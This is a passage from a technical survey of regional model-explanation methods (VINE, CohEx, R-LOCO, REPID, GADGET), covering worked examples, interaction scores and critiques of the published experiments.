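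If VINE formed clusters only for x1 and used the plain PD curve for x3, the score would be a perfect 1. A set of plots can therefore score higher on the Information Ceiling by showing an interaction only once, even though a reader may want to see it in the plots for both features. A higher score than PD is still good evidence that VINE's curves contain real information. The comparison with ICE is harder to interpret.

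### When one split cannot describe a cluster

Herbinger and colleagues, in their paper on REPID, a method that builds its regions directly from rules, object that VINE's user must choose the number of clusters, which is not easy, and that rules from separate trees often overlap. They simulated 500 observations in which the slope of x2 depends on two other features, and fitted a random forest. The underlying formula has these slopes:

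| | x1 at most 0 | x1 above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x3 = 0 | 8 | 16 |
| x3 = 1 | −8 | 0 |

With two clusters, VINE separated the curves by x3, the feature involved in the stronger of the two interactions. With five clusters, which the merging step reduced to three, the result was worse. Two of the groups still contained curves with clearly different slopes, and their average curves represented them badly.

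The single-split trees can explain much of this. Each cell of the table holds about a quarter of the observations. Suppose the clustering has found exactly the cell with slope −8. The rules "x3 = 1" and "x1 at most 0" both cover the whole cell, but half of the observations that satisfy the first rule have a slope of 0, and half of those that satisfy the second have a slope of 8. Each rule classifies 75% of the observations correctly, so the choice between them depends on chance. VINE may then label a falling curve "x1 at most 0", although the prediction rises for half of the observations that satisfy this rule.

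A tree with two levels would describe all four cells exactly. VINE's limit of one split keeps the labels short, but asking for more clusters then can't reveal a pattern that needs two conditions. The merging step may even hide such a pattern by joining groups that the clustering had correctly separated.

### Recomputing the explanations inside each group

VINE can compute its ICE curves once and then cluster them, because an observation's curve depends only on the model and that observation. Many other local explanations, such as Shapley values, also depend on reference data. In the running example, the model's slope in x1 is −3 where x3 is at most 0 and 3 elsewhere. If the slope were 3 everywhere, the Shapley value of x1 for the observation with x1 = 0.5 and x3 = 0.5 would rise from 0.75 to 1.5, even though the model would behave the same near that observation.

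In *CohEx*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) require, among other things, that the explanation of a group, which they call a cohort, have no such leaks. They test for leaks by replacing the model with one that behaves identically inside the cohort but gives random outputs for some observations outside it, and measuring how much the explanation changes.

CohEx also requires that local explanations within a cohort be close to the cohort's average, and that the cohorts be few and not overlap in the input space. The last requirement is stability, meaning that repeated runs should produce similar cohorts and that adding one random observation to a cohort should barely change its explanation.

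A made-up medical example illustrates the goal. A model predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of relatives who have it. Age matters more on average, but both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives. Only age matters for middle-aged patients and for young patients with few affected relatives, and neither feature matters for old patients.

The difficulty is that the cohorts depend on the explanations, while the explanations depend on the cohorts. CohEx therefore alternates between the two:

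1. Pick some observations at random as centres, and assign every observation to its nearest centre in the input space.
2. Recompute each observation's local explanation, using only its own cohort as reference data.
3. Look for better centres by adding and removing them, so that the cohorts these centres define have more similar explanations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the spread of explanations within cohorts stops falling.

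The procedure may never converge, because each new set of cohorts changes the explanations. CohEx therefore stops after a fixed number of rounds without improvement, starts again from new random centres, and keeps the best result. The user sets the expected number of cohorts, and CohEx penalises any excess. Each observation belongs to the cohort with the nearest centre, so cohorts cannot overlap and the borders between them are flat.

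Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with several alternatives on the medical example, hourly bike rentals and images of handwritten digits. They adapted VINE and REPID to group the same kind of importance scores as CohEx, so the results don't apply directly to the original methods, which use ICE curves. These are the averages for the bike data, with Shapley values as the local explanation and four cohorts per method.

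| Method | Spread within cohorts | Change when the model changes elsewhere | Agreement between runs | Change after adding one observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE (adapted) | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% | 3.08 |
| REPID (adapted) | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% | 2.11 |
| CohEx without recomputing | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% | 2.60 |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% | 0.10 |

Meng and colleagues designed recomputing to make the explanations less sensitive to changes in the model elsewhere, and with it such changes move the explanations about a sixth as far. In the medical example, only CohEx found a cohort where family history mattered more than age. Regrouping the scores it starts from could not have found this cohort, because those scores rank age higher for almost every patient.

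CohEx's lower spread is weaker evidence. VINE groups observations purely by explanation and doesn't need its groups to be compact in the input space, so it should have the lower spread on the same scores. As Meng and colleagues point out, CohEx gets a lower figure because its spread is measured on different, recomputed scores. Even so, CohEx didn't have the lowest spread in the medical example, where it reached 0.0006, against 0.0005 for REPID combined with a method for reweighting the scores. On the digits, CohEx reached 1.31 against 1.33 for the same combination, a difference far smaller than the variation between CohEx's own runs.

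CohEx's main weakness is low agreement between runs. Its adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was 44%, so two runs on the same model and data can give an analyst quite different cohorts. REPID scored 100% because its tree search involves no randomness and the data never changed. In the medical example, where the local explanations themselves were random, REPID's agreement fell to 47%, close to CohEx's 41%. Meng and colleagues leave the instability of the cohorts as an open problem.

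### Grouping by what each feature adds to the fit

R-LOCO, which Amoukou and Brunel presented at NeurIPS in 2025, avoids reference data in a different way, by replacing Shapley values altogether. Amoukou and Brunel think these values measure the wrong thing. Their main example is the model that switches from x1 and x2 to x3 and x4 as x6 passes 0. In this example, x3 gets a nonzero Shapley value even where the model ignores it.

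For example, suppose all coefficients are 1 and the features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. For an observation with x6 at most 0, x1 = 0.2 and x3 = 0.8, the model uses x1 and ignores x3. If x3 comes before x6 in the random order, adding x3 raises the average prediction by 0.4, since the model uses x3 in half of all cases. If x3 comes after x6, adding it changes nothing. The Shapley value of x3 is the average of these two changes, 0.2. Adding x1 raises the average prediction by 0.1 before x6 and by 0.2 after it, so x1 has a Shapley value of 0.15, which is lower than that of x3 even though the model ignores x3 here.

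Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for models made of linear pieces, which include many neural networks. Their objection applies only to features that matter somewhere else, because a feature that the model uses nowhere still has a Shapley value of zero.

They make a similar case against LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the black box's predictions at random points, giving more weight to points close to the observation. In a version of the same example where x1 and x3 had coefficients of zero, LIME still gave them non-zero coefficients. Some error of this kind is unavoidable with random points, so LIME's sensitivity to its settings seems more worrying. On a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, halving the width of the neighbourhood reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients.

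R-LOCO (regional leave-out covariates) asks how much worse a prediction becomes without a feature. It trains one model f on all the features, and for each feature j another model f₋ⱼ that never sees it. The score of feature j for observation i is the increase in squared error, relative to the variance of the outcome:

Δⱼ(i) = [(yᵢ − f₋ⱼ(xᵢ))² − (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²] / variance of y

Each observation now has one score per feature, and R-LOCO clusters the observations by these scores. Any clustering algorithm can be used, but the default is affinity propagation, which determines the number of clusters from the data. The explanation for an observation is the average score of each feature across its cluster.

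In the piecewise example with exact models, the scores of x3 and x4 are zero whenever x6 is at most 0, because leaving these features out does not increase the prediction error there. Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely inside one piece of the model, the coefficients of the other pieces do not affect its explanation. If some members come from another piece, the error in the explanation grows in proportion to their share of the cluster.

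R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so analysts can use it when they cannot query the model. However, it describes newly trained models, which may differ from the black box.

Squaring the errors also discards the direction of an effect. In the running example, the points x1 = 0.5, x3 = 0.5 and x1 = 0.5, x3 = −0.5 have identical scores for every feature, although their slopes in x1 are 3 and −3. R-LOCO therefore cannot separate the two groups that VINE finds. Amoukou and Brunel give a similar counterexample, f = x2 · sign(x1), and suggest adding the signed differences f − f₋ⱼ to the scores.

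That doesn't solve the problem. In their counterexample, an observation with x1 negative and x2 = −0.5 and another with x1 positive and x2 = 0.5 both have a prediction of 0.5. The two observations have the same scores, including the signed ones, yet raising x2 lowers the first prediction and raises the second. A signed difference shows whether a feature's current value pushed the prediction up or down. To know what would happen if the value changed, we need a slope or a curve.

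### R-LOCO's experiments

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three artificial models whose active features they knew for every observation. For an observation with k active features, they counted how many of those features appeared among a method's k highest-ranked features. The results are averages over 50 runs.

| Method | Linear pieces | Curved effects | Interactions inside regions |
|---|---|---|---|
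| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO with tree-based clustering | 90% | 73% | 50% |
| Same scores averaged over all data | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

Comparing R-LOCO with the same scores averaged over all the data shows the benefit of regions. The figures for Shapley values are harder to accept. In the model with linear pieces, the exact Shapley value is three quarters of the feature's value for an active feature and one quarter for an inactive one. Active features should therefore fill about 80% of the top two places, or somewhat fewer if x6 sometimes ranks there too. The reported 41% doesn't fit this formula, even though Amoukou and Brunel computed the values with an exact algorithm. Their theoretical objection is still valid, but the experiment probably exaggerates how often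 it matters.

The number of clusters had little effect. With k-means, a standard algorithm that needs the number in advance, R-LOCO found between 96% and 98% of the active features in the linear model, whether it used 2, 4, 8 or 20 clusters. Dividing a true region into several clusters does not harm the averages as long as each cluster has enough members. However, it makes the result longer to read, and twenty clusters are too many to summarize a model with two pieces.

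Amoukou and Brunel trained boosted tree models on two real datasets, one on diabetes and one on California house prices. They then set to zero the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much the model's error grew. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the California data, it was best at identifying the top three features, but FD-Trees, which looks for regions where different explanations agree, was slightly better beyond those three. Clustering Shapley values and averaging them within clusters was no better than using the individual Shapley values.

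This test suits R-LOCO because it measures error, and R-LOCO's scores are changes in error. Zero can also be an unrealistic value for a feature. For example, setting a house's latitude to zero places it on the equator, unless the data has been rescaled.

R-LOCO does most of its computation during training. On the California data, training took 33.5 seconds and used 2.7 gigabytes of memory, and explaining the test observations then took 0.03 seconds. Computing Shapley values took 20.7 seconds and used very little memory.

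### From clusters back to inputs

*GRANITE* classes VINE and CohEx together as clustering methods that reduce interactions. The argument for these methods is that their groups can take whatever shape the model's behaviour has. The same freedom makes it harder to tell whether the groups are real, to assign a new observation to a group, and to describe a group to someone else.

Clustering algorithms return groups even when no real groups exist. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reports an example from a related problem, clustering fitted models instead of observations. The procedure still found two groups on average after the outcome labels were shuffled, which destroys any real relationship with the outcome.

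*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) uses a more careful procedure. It fits a separate linear model for each of 157 cars, based mainly on cars with similar predicted fuel economy, and clusters the coefficients. The silhouette score, which compares an item's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, was highest for three groups. The linear models are then refitted 100 times with small random disturbances. Each set of coefficients is clustered, and the procedure records how often each pair of cars ends up together. Clustering these frequencies gives the final groups. The number of cylinders helped to predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars, and engine displacement helped among the most efficient. Repeating the fits protects against groups that appear in only one of them. The procedure can't show that three groups are better than leaving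 the cars undivided, because the silhouette score isn't defined for a single group.

R-LOCO has particular trouble with new observations because its scores require the true outcome, which isn't known yet. It therefore assigns each new observation to a cluster by its distance from the cluster's members in the input space. The published formula adds up these distances, which favours small clusters. If the slope in the running example changed at x3 = 0.5 instead of 0, and the clusters were exactly right, one cluster would hold a quarter of the data and the formula would assign every new observation to that cluster.

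Averaging the distances would be better, but if we measure distance by adding up the differences in each feature, the border would be near x3 = 0.22, and about 14% of new observations would still get the wrong group's explanation. VINE has less trouble with new observations, because an analyst can compute the ICE curve of each one and see which group it resembles.

The most serious objection to CohEx is that its cohorts lack a short description. CohEx defines a cohort by its centre, and the distance to a centre involves every feature. In the running example, two centres that differ only in x3 would give the simple border x3 = 0. With eleven features, the border usually depends on a weighted sum of all of them, which few readers could use. Meng and colleagues suggest that future versions restrict the cohorts to simple rules.

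Amoukou and Brunel instead train a small decision tree to predict the cluster from the inputs. For the model with linear pieces, they note that the tree splits first at x6 = 0, the true border. But the tree gives 78% of the observations with x6 above 0 the same label as those on the other side of the border, where the model uses different features. Only the rest, which have x4 below −0.56, get a different label.

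This probably happens because R-LOCO's scores depend on the size of an observation's feature values as well as on the piece of the model that applies. When the active features are all close to zero, leaving any of them out makes little difference, so such observations get similar scores on both sides of the border. The clusters can be good enough to rank the features correctly without matching the regions an analyst would want to name.

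Searching for rules from the start avoids the translation, but the tree-based version of R-LOCO found 7 to 17 percentage points fewer active features than the default version. On the model with interactions, the tree failed to find good rules even though the true regions have simple borders at x3 = 0 and x8 = 0. It did no better than using no regions at all, while R-LOCO reached 94% when given the true regions.

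For most analyses, rules still seem better as the final result, because a reader can check whether an observation satisfies "working day and hour before 7" without running any software. Clusters are more useful as a check on the rules. If clustering the same local explanations into the same number of groups leaves much less variation within groups than the rules do, the tree has missed a border or the model's behaviour doesn't follow simple borders.

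## Splitting the data for one feature of interest: REPID

REPID (regional effect plots with implicit interaction detection) skips the clustering and searches for rules directly. It takes the mean-centred ICE curves and their risk, and uses the split search of a decision tree to reduce that risk. The analyst picks one feature of interest, and every other feature can serve as a split feature. The procedure that Herbinger and colleagues published in 2022 has four steps:

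1. Compute each observation's ICE curve for the feature of interest and subtract the curve's mean.
2. For every other feature and every threshold, divide the observations into those at or below the threshold and those above it, and add the risks of the two groups.
3. Keep the feature and threshold with the smallest sum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 inside each group until a stopping rule applies.

The four observations from the running example have x3 values of −0.8, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Two of their curves fall and two rise, and their total risk is 72. They can be split on x3 in three places.

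| Border on x3 | Risk below | Risk above | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −0.8 and −0.2 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Between −0.2 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.9 | 48 | 0 | 48 |

In the top row, the group above the border contains one falling curve and two rising ones. At x1 = −1 their centred values are 3, −3 and −3, which average −1. The squared distances from that average are 16, 4 and 4, which sum to 24, and x1 = 1 adds another 24.

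REPID therefore places the border between −0.2 and 0.3. But four observations are too few to trust a split. Even if their x2 values were in random order, some threshold on x2 would separate the falling curves from the rising ones one time in three. With 500 observations this practically never happens, but each split leaves smaller groups, so chance separations become more likely deep in the tree. This is one reason to set a minimum group size, along with a maximum depth and a minimum improvement per split.

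For a categorical feature, REPID tries every way of dividing the categories into two groups. There are 15 ways to divide five categories and 524,287 ways to divide 20.

REPID needs few model predictions. It never splits on the feature of interest, so each observation's ICE curve and that curve's mean stay the same whichever region the observation falls in. With 500 observations and 20 grid points, 10,000 predictions are enough for the whole tree.

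### What the theorems establish

Herbinger and colleagues proved that the risk contains only interactions with the feature of interest, so splitting on a feature can lower the risk only if that feature changes the shape of the curves.

They also proved that if the two risks after a split add up to zero, every centred curve equals its regional average at every grid point. The regional PD curve then gives the exact change in each member's prediction when the feature of interest moves from one grid point to another. The members' predictions can still differ in height, and the other features can still interact with each other.

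The theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will find the splits that bring the risk to zero. Suppose the slope of x1 is 3 when x2 and x3 have the same sign, and −3 when their signs differ. Splitting at x2 = 0 and then at x3 = 0 would bring the risk to zero. But after any single split on x2 or x3, both slopes are still equally common on each side. If the search requires every split to reduce the risk, it will either make no split or split on a chance irregularity in the sample.

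### Interaction importance and the interaction R²

The risk that a split removes also measures the strength of an interaction. For a region P that the algorithm divides into a left and a right part, the importance of the split is

[Risk(P) − Risk(left) − Risk(right)] / Risk(all data)

The interaction importance of a split feature is the sum of this quantity over all the splits that use the feature. Adding up the splits of all features gives the interaction R²:

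R² = 1 − (sum of the risks of the final regions) / Risk(all data)

An R² of 0 means the regional curves fit the ICE curves no better than the global PD curve does, and an R² of 1 means they fit perfectly.

In the four-observation example, the split in the middle has an importance of (72 − 0)/72 = 1. If the tree had first split between −0.8 and −0.2, that split would have had an importance of 24/72, or one third. A further split in the middle would then have removed the remaining 48, for an importance of two thirds. The total importance of x3 is 1 in both cases.

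Herbinger and colleagues tried this on the simulation that had caused problems for VINE, where the slope of x2 is 8, 16, −8 or 0 depending on x1 and x3. We can calculate the expected importances of x1 and x3 from the formula. The four slopes are equally common and average 4, so their variance is (16 + 144 + 144 + 16)/4 = 80. Observations with x3 = 0 have an average slope of 12 and those with x3 = 1 an average of −4, so the split on x3 removes 64 of the 80. The split on x1 removes the other 16, so the expected importances are 80% for x3 and 20% for x1.

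REPID, applied to a random forest of 500 trees, split first on x3, with an importance of 83.5%. It then split both resulting groups on x1, with importances of 7.4% and 6.6%, or 14% together. The R² was 97.5%, and none of the three irrelevant features appeared in REPID's tree.

REPID explains the forest, not the formula behind the data, so the shares can differ from 80% and 20% without being wrong. Chance imbalances among 500 observations would typically shift them by only about a percentage point, so the forest has probably learned a weaker version of the interaction with x1. The remaining 2.5% is variation in the forest's curves that the formula doesn't contain. An analyst who wants to learn about the data, not just the model, needs separate evidence that the model is accurate.

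Interaction importance is easy to interpret in this simulation because x1 and x3 change the slope independently of each other. Suppose instead that the slope is 8 when x1 is above 0 and x3 = 1, and 0 otherwise. The two features then matter equally, but the one the tree splits on first gets an importance of one third and the other gets two thirds, because most of the gain comes from the second split. Which feature comes first depends on the sample, so their ranking is meaningless.

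A missing feature can mislead too. Another of the paper's simulations uses

y = x1 + 4·x2 + 3·x2·x3 + 5·x2·x4 + 7·x2·x5

with x2 as the feature of interest. The slope of x2 varies smoothly here, and x5, x4 and x3 account for 59%, 30% and 11% of its variance. Cutting an evenly spread feature in the middle removes three quarters of its contribution. On the exact formula, the best greedy tree splits on x5, then on x4, and then on x5 again, because a second cut on x5 still gains more than a first cut on x3. These eight regions reach an R² of 78%, and x3 has an importance of zero although it does interact with x2. Deeper trees solve this. With up to seven levels, REPID on average ranked all three interactions correctly, for four kinds of model, and its scores varied much less between runs than the H-statistic did. The cost is a longer list of regions to read.

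### Comparison with other interaction scores

Herbinger and colleagues compared REPID's ranking with three scores that don't produce regions. One was the H-statistic, the share of two features' joint effect that their separate effects don't capture.

Another was Greenwell's index, from *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*. It fixes one feature at different values, measures how spread out the other feature's PD curve is each time, and computes how much this spread varies. It then swaps the two features, repeats the calculation, and averages the two results.

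The third score is the sum of a pair's absolute SHAP interaction values, divided by the total for all pairs that include the feature of interest. A SHAP interaction value is the part of a prediction that Shapley values attribute to two features jointly.

The test data had 1,000 observations of four features between −1 and 1. The formula was the sum of the four features and the products x1·x2, x2·x3, x1·x3 and x1·x2·x3. The feature of interest was x2, so x1 and x3 should score equally and x4 should score zero. All four methods gave this result on average over 30 repetitions. Herbinger and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time.

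| Change | Correct ranking | REPID | H-statistic | Greenwell's index | SHAP interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x1 cut to 0.1 | tie | tie | x1 ahead | x3 ahead | tie |
| All main effects cut to 0.1, x1·x2 doubled | x1 ahead | x1 ahead | tie | x1 ahead | x1 ahead |
| Correlation of about 0.9 between x1 and x2 | tie | tie | x3 ahead | tie | x1 ahead |

The H-statistic misrepresents the strength of an interaction because its denominator includes the main effects. In the original formula, H² for x1 and x2 is 1/7, or 0.14. Cutting the main effect of x1 to 0.1 raises H² to 0.25, although the interaction is unchanged. When all the main effects are small, H² is nearly the same for the doubled interaction (0.99) as for the other one (0.94). Positive correlation between x1 and x2 lowers H² to about 0.07 because it increases the variance of their joint effect.

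Greenwell's index has a different weakness: it uses the spread of a PD curve, which doesn't show whether the curve rises or falls. In the running example, the PD curve of x1 rises by 6 when x3 is fixed above 0 and falls by 6 when x3 is fixed below 0. The spread is the same in both cases, so this half of the index detects no interaction, but the other half, which uses the curve of x3, does.

SHAP interaction values contain the average of x1·x2 over the data. This average is zero for independent features but positive for positively correlated ones, which raises the correlated pair's score.

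The comparison somewhat favours REPID, because the fitted model was linear with the correct terms and so extrapolates well. The "correct" ranking in the correlated case also assumes that an interaction's strength is its coefficient. Someone who wants to know how much an interaction contributes to the actual predictions could reasonably prefer a score that changes with the correlation. The other methods' results for small main effects are harder to defend.

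Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, worked out exactly when the H-statistic reverses a ranking. Let Δ be the variance of two features' interaction and M the variance of their separate effects, so that H² = Δ/(M + Δ). A stronger interaction ranks below a weaker one whenever its ratio M/Δ is larger. In their example, all features are either −1 or 1 and the model is

f = 10·x1 + x1·x2 + ε·x3·x4

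where ε is a tiny error that the model has learned. H² is 1/101 for the real interaction and 1 for the spurious one, however small ε is. More data would shrink ε without repairing the ranking.

This happens often in fitted models. On boosted tree models for twelve known functions, 48% of the true interactions were in the top 15 pairs when ranked by H², compared with 88% when ranked by Δ alone. Most of the false pairs near the top of the H² ranking joined two features that had no effect on the outcome.

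REPID also uses a divisor, the risk of all the data. For one feature of interest, this number is the same for every split feature, so it can't change their ranking. Comparisons between different features of interest are less reliable. In a simulation with ten features, Herbinger and colleagues sometimes found high importances for interactions with x10, which had no effect. The curves of x10 barely varied, so removing a trivial amount of risk counted as a large share. The researchers suggest requiring a minimum absolute reduction before a split. Reporting the average squared distance of the curves next to R² would also show when this happens.

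In the same simulation, x2 interacted with five other features, some of them in complicated ways. REPID identified exactly those five for both an additive model and boosted trees. For the additive model, the H-statistic missed the interaction with x1 in most of the 30 runs, probably because x1 had a large main effect. Herbinger and colleagues had allowed both models to learn only the true interactions, so the test shows that REPID correctly identifies the interactions a model has learned, but it gives little evidence about how REPID performs when a model has learned false ones.

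### Age and survival on the Titanic

Herbinger and colleagues also applied REPID to a random forest that predicts survival for 891 Titanic passengers. The forest had a balanced accuracy of 0.8, which is the average of its accuracy among survivors and among those who died. The global PD curve for age falls until about 20 and is then flat. They allowed up to three levels of splits and required at least 30 passengers per region.

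Sex was the most important split feature, with an importance of 0.28, followed by passenger class (0.17), fare (0.13) and port of embarkation (0.06). For women who paid a high fare or travelled in first or second class, predicted survival is high at every age and rises slightly until 30. For women in third class with cheap tickets, predicted survival falls with age. For men in second and third class, it drops steeply between infancy and the twenties, so boys' predicted chance of survival is several times that of adult men.

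The R² is 0.64, so the regions remove nearly two thirds of the variation in the shape of the age curves. "Age makes little difference for women in first class" is a good summary of the regional curve, but the rest of the variation remains within the regions, so some women in this one will have curves that look different.

The age curve also calls for caution because the forest used each passenger's title, such as Mr, Mrs or Master, the title for a boy. An ICE curve changes a man's age but keeps his title, so the average includes predictions for five-year-olds called Mr. The forest may have learned part of the advantage of boys from the title, and that part cannot appear in the age curve.

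In a dataset on 332 Pima women, skin fold thickness appeared from the global curve to have no influence on the predicted risk of diabetes. REPID split mainly on blood glucose. Above a glucose level of 133, the predicted risk rises with skin fold thickness and then falls. Among women with lower glucose and at most five pregnancies, it falls slightly until skin fold thickness reaches about 20 millimetres, then rises. The R² was only 0.49, so these curves are rougher summaries than the ones for the Titanic.

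### Extrapolation and correlated split features

REPID inherits the extrapolation of ICE curves, as the REPID paper's example with California house prices illustrates. The feature of interest is longitude, and the main split feature is latitude, with an importance of 0.49. From west to east, predicted prices fall in the north but rise in the parts of the south that are not inland. California runs from north-west to south-east, so moving a Los Angeles neighbourhood west to the longitude of San Francisco puts it in the Pacific, and the neural network still returns a price for it. Some of the difference between north and south may come from such predictions.

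How badly correlation affects the splits depends on the model. In the 2023 experiment by Herbinger and colleagues, the search split on the wrong feature first in 30% of the runs on a neural network, but in only 1 of 30 runs on an additive model with the correct terms. The experiment used an extended search that could split on all three features, and the wrong choice was always x1, which REPID would rule out if x1 were the feature of interest. REPID would not prevent the other problem with the neural network, which was that the borders on x3 became less precise, varying over a range of 0.19 compared with 0.09 without correlation.

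Herbinger's dissertation, which includes REPID, treats extrapolation separately, using a different tree. That tree explains how a learning algorithm's settings affect its performance, and it splits off regions where data are sparse and the estimates uncertain. REPID doesn't separate such regions from the rest, so an analyst has to check where the observations in each region lie.

Correlation among the split features causes a different error. Suppose that x2 in the running example had the same sign as x3 in 90% of observations, instead of being independent. Splitting at x2 = 0 would then give two groups in which 90% of the slopes agree, which removes 64% of the risk even though the model doesn't use x2. The split on x3 is still better here because it removes all of the risk, but with a stronger correlation or a less accurate model, the difference between the two splits can disappear.

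*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), which uses similar splits to build a prediction model, acknowledges that it shares this limitation with REPID. It argues that either choice recovers the structure of the interaction, and only the label on the region is uncertain. That is a fair defence if the regions are meant to improve predictions, but the label is central to an explanation. Splitting Titanic passengers by sex or by title would produce nearly the same groups, but people would draw different conclusions from the two rules.

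### Separate regions for every feature

Even with independent features and a perfect model, REPID produces a new set of regions for each feature of interest. For x1 in the running example, one border at x3 = 0 gives an R² of 1. If x3 is the feature of interest, only x1 and x2 can define borders. The prediction jumps by 6·x1 as x3 passes 0, so the jump is different for every value of x1. A border at x1 = 0 removes 75% of the risk, and four equal regions remove 94%, but no finite number of regions removes all of it.

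The model contains a single interaction, but REPID gives the analyst two unrelated partitions for it. Herbinger and colleagues name this as one of REPID's main limitations when several features are of interest. With ten such features there are ten trees, and the analyst has to find an observation's region in each tree to describe how the model treats it.

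## One set of regions for several features: GADGET

REPID grows a separate tree for each feature, and the regions of different trees usually partly overlap. If three of the trees have four regions each, an observation can fall into any of 64 combinations of regions. Herbinger and colleagues designed GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects) to avoid this. It grows one tree for all the features, so each observation belongs to a single region, and the analyst can read the effect curves of all the features in that region.

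### The two sets of features

The analyst gives GADGET two sets of features. S contains the features of interest, whose local explanations should be alike within each region. Z contains the split features, whose values may define the borders between regions. The sets can be identical, overlap or share no features. A bank that wants to know how income and debt affect its credit scores at different ages could put income and debt in S and only age in Z.

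The search works like REPID's, except that only features in Z can define the borders and the risk is summed over all the features in S. For a feature z in Z and a threshold t, the score is

Score(z, t) = Σ over features j in S of [Riskⱼ(left) + Riskⱼ(right)]

GADGET makes the split with the lowest score.

GADGET works with any local explanation that satisfies the local decomposability axiom, including centred ICE curves, ALE derivatives and Shapley values. REPID is a special case of GADGET, because the two methods' scores are the same when S contains one feature, Z contains all the others, and the local explanations are centred ICE curves. Each feature outside S gets one global curve, which is adequate only if that feature doesn't interact with any other.

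In the running example, REPID needed different borders for x1 and x3, and no finite number of regions removed all the risk of x3. The table shows what GADGET finds if S and Z both contain all three features. The risks are calculated from centred ICE curves with the exact formula, then divided by the number of observations and the number of grid points over the full range. The risk of x2 is always 0.

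| Border | Risk of x1 | Risk of x3 | Share of total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | – |
| x1 = 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 81% |
| x2 = 0 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| x3 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Both features now share a single split at x3 = 0. Herbinger and colleagues also got a single split on their neural network, at x3 = −0.003.

### Features that are both explained and split on

In that split, x3 belongs to both S and Z. Each region covers only half the range of x3, so GADGET has to re-centre the ICE curves of x3 within each region. Otherwise, x3 would have a risk of 1.5 instead of 0. Re-centring requires no new predictions, but GADGET has to do it for every threshold on a feature in S.

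The shorter range can mislead the search. Suppose the model is f = x1·x2, with independent features between −1 and 1, and that S contains only x1 while Z contains both features. A border at x2 = 0 separates the rising curves from the falling ones and removes 75% of the risk. A border at x1 = 0 leaves rising and falling curves mixed on both sides but removes 87.5%, because centred curves spread less over a shorter range and each observation counts at only half as many grid points. By the published formula, GADGET would choose the border at x1 = 0, although this split gives no information about the interaction.

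REPID avoids this because it never splits on the feature of interest, and a GADGET user with one feature of interest should leave that feature out of Z too. If both features are in S, the two borders tie, and a border on either feature is useful for the other feature's curves. ALE avoids the problem in this example as long as its intervals stay the same. Each observation counts only in its own interval, and a border on x1 doesn't change how much the slopes of x1 vary within an interval.

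### Why the effects add up inside a region

If a feature has zero risk in a region, its ICE curves there are parallel. Moving the feature changes every prediction by the same amount, whatever the values of the other features. Now suppose this is true of all the features, and change one observation into another, one feature at a time. The thresholds make each region a box, so every intermediate point is still inside it. We can read the change at each step from one feature's curve, and the steps add up to the whole difference between the two predictions. In such a region the model is

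f(x) = constant + Σ over features j of regional PDⱼ(xⱼ)

If the features in S are the only ones with zero risk, the sum of their curves describes their joint effect, but the features outside S may still interact with each other.

The neural network came close to this. From the regional PD curves, Herbinger and colleagues estimated the model as a constant plus −2.9·x1 + 1.05·x3 below the border and 2.93·x1 + 1.07·x3 above it. The true slopes are −3 and 3 for x1, and 1 for x3. The ALE curves gave similar values except for the slope of x3 below the border, which was 1.26, possibly because the network learned a steep ramp near the border.

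Herbinger and colleagues proved that the risk reaches zero after enough splits if Z contains every feature that interacts with a feature in S. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since a region with a single observation always has zero risk. They also note that analysts rarely want to split until the risk reaches zero.

In practice, it matters more how good the additive description is when some risk remains. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* bounds its error for models in which each feature has its own regions. It writes the black box as a sum of contributions, one per feature, and measures how much each contribution varies around its regional curve. The mean squared error of the best additive description is at most the number of features times the sum of these variations. The proof assumes that each feature is independent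 of the others within its regions.

The bound is loose. Before any split in the running example, we can assign the whole interaction to x1, whose contribution then has a variation of 3. With three features the bound is 9, but the actual error is 3. The bound still gives us a good reason to reduce the risk, but it doesn't estimate the remaining error well.

### When an interacting feature is missing from Z

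Suppose S contains x1 and Z contains only x2. Wherever GADGET splits x2, about half the slopes in each region are 3 and half are −3, apart from chance imbalances in small groups. The regional curves of x1 are therefore as flat as the global one. The search would probably stop immediately, and an analyst who looked only at the curves could conclude that x1 has no effect.

A missing split feature is harder to notice when the others already explain most of the variation. Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET with ALE to a random forest trained on the bike data. With hour and type of day in both sets, GADGET split once, between working days and days off, and reduced the total risk by 88%. When they added temperature to both sets, GADGET also split the working days by temperature, which reduced the variation in the effect of the hour by a further 15%.

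The risk of temperature itself fell by only 3%. Herbinger and colleagues conclude that interactions can be asymmetric, so that temperature changes the effect of the hour but not the reverse. The 3% is weak evidence for this because it measures only what the splits on type of day and temperature removed. If the effect of temperature depends on the hour, a split on the hour might remove much more, and the tree they describe has no such split. The effect does depend on the hour in the bike rental model of *Interpretability-by-Design*, where temperature matters by day and barely at night. PINT, Herbinger and colleagues' permutation procedure for detecting interactions, supports their conclusion better, because it found none for temperature in their forest.

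### Per-feature and total R²

For a single feature in S, GADGET's R² is the same as REPID's interaction R², except that it is computed over the shared regions.

The total R² describes the fit for all of S:

Total R² = 1 − (sum over final regions and features j in S of Riskⱼ(region)) / (sum over features j in S of Riskⱼ(all data))

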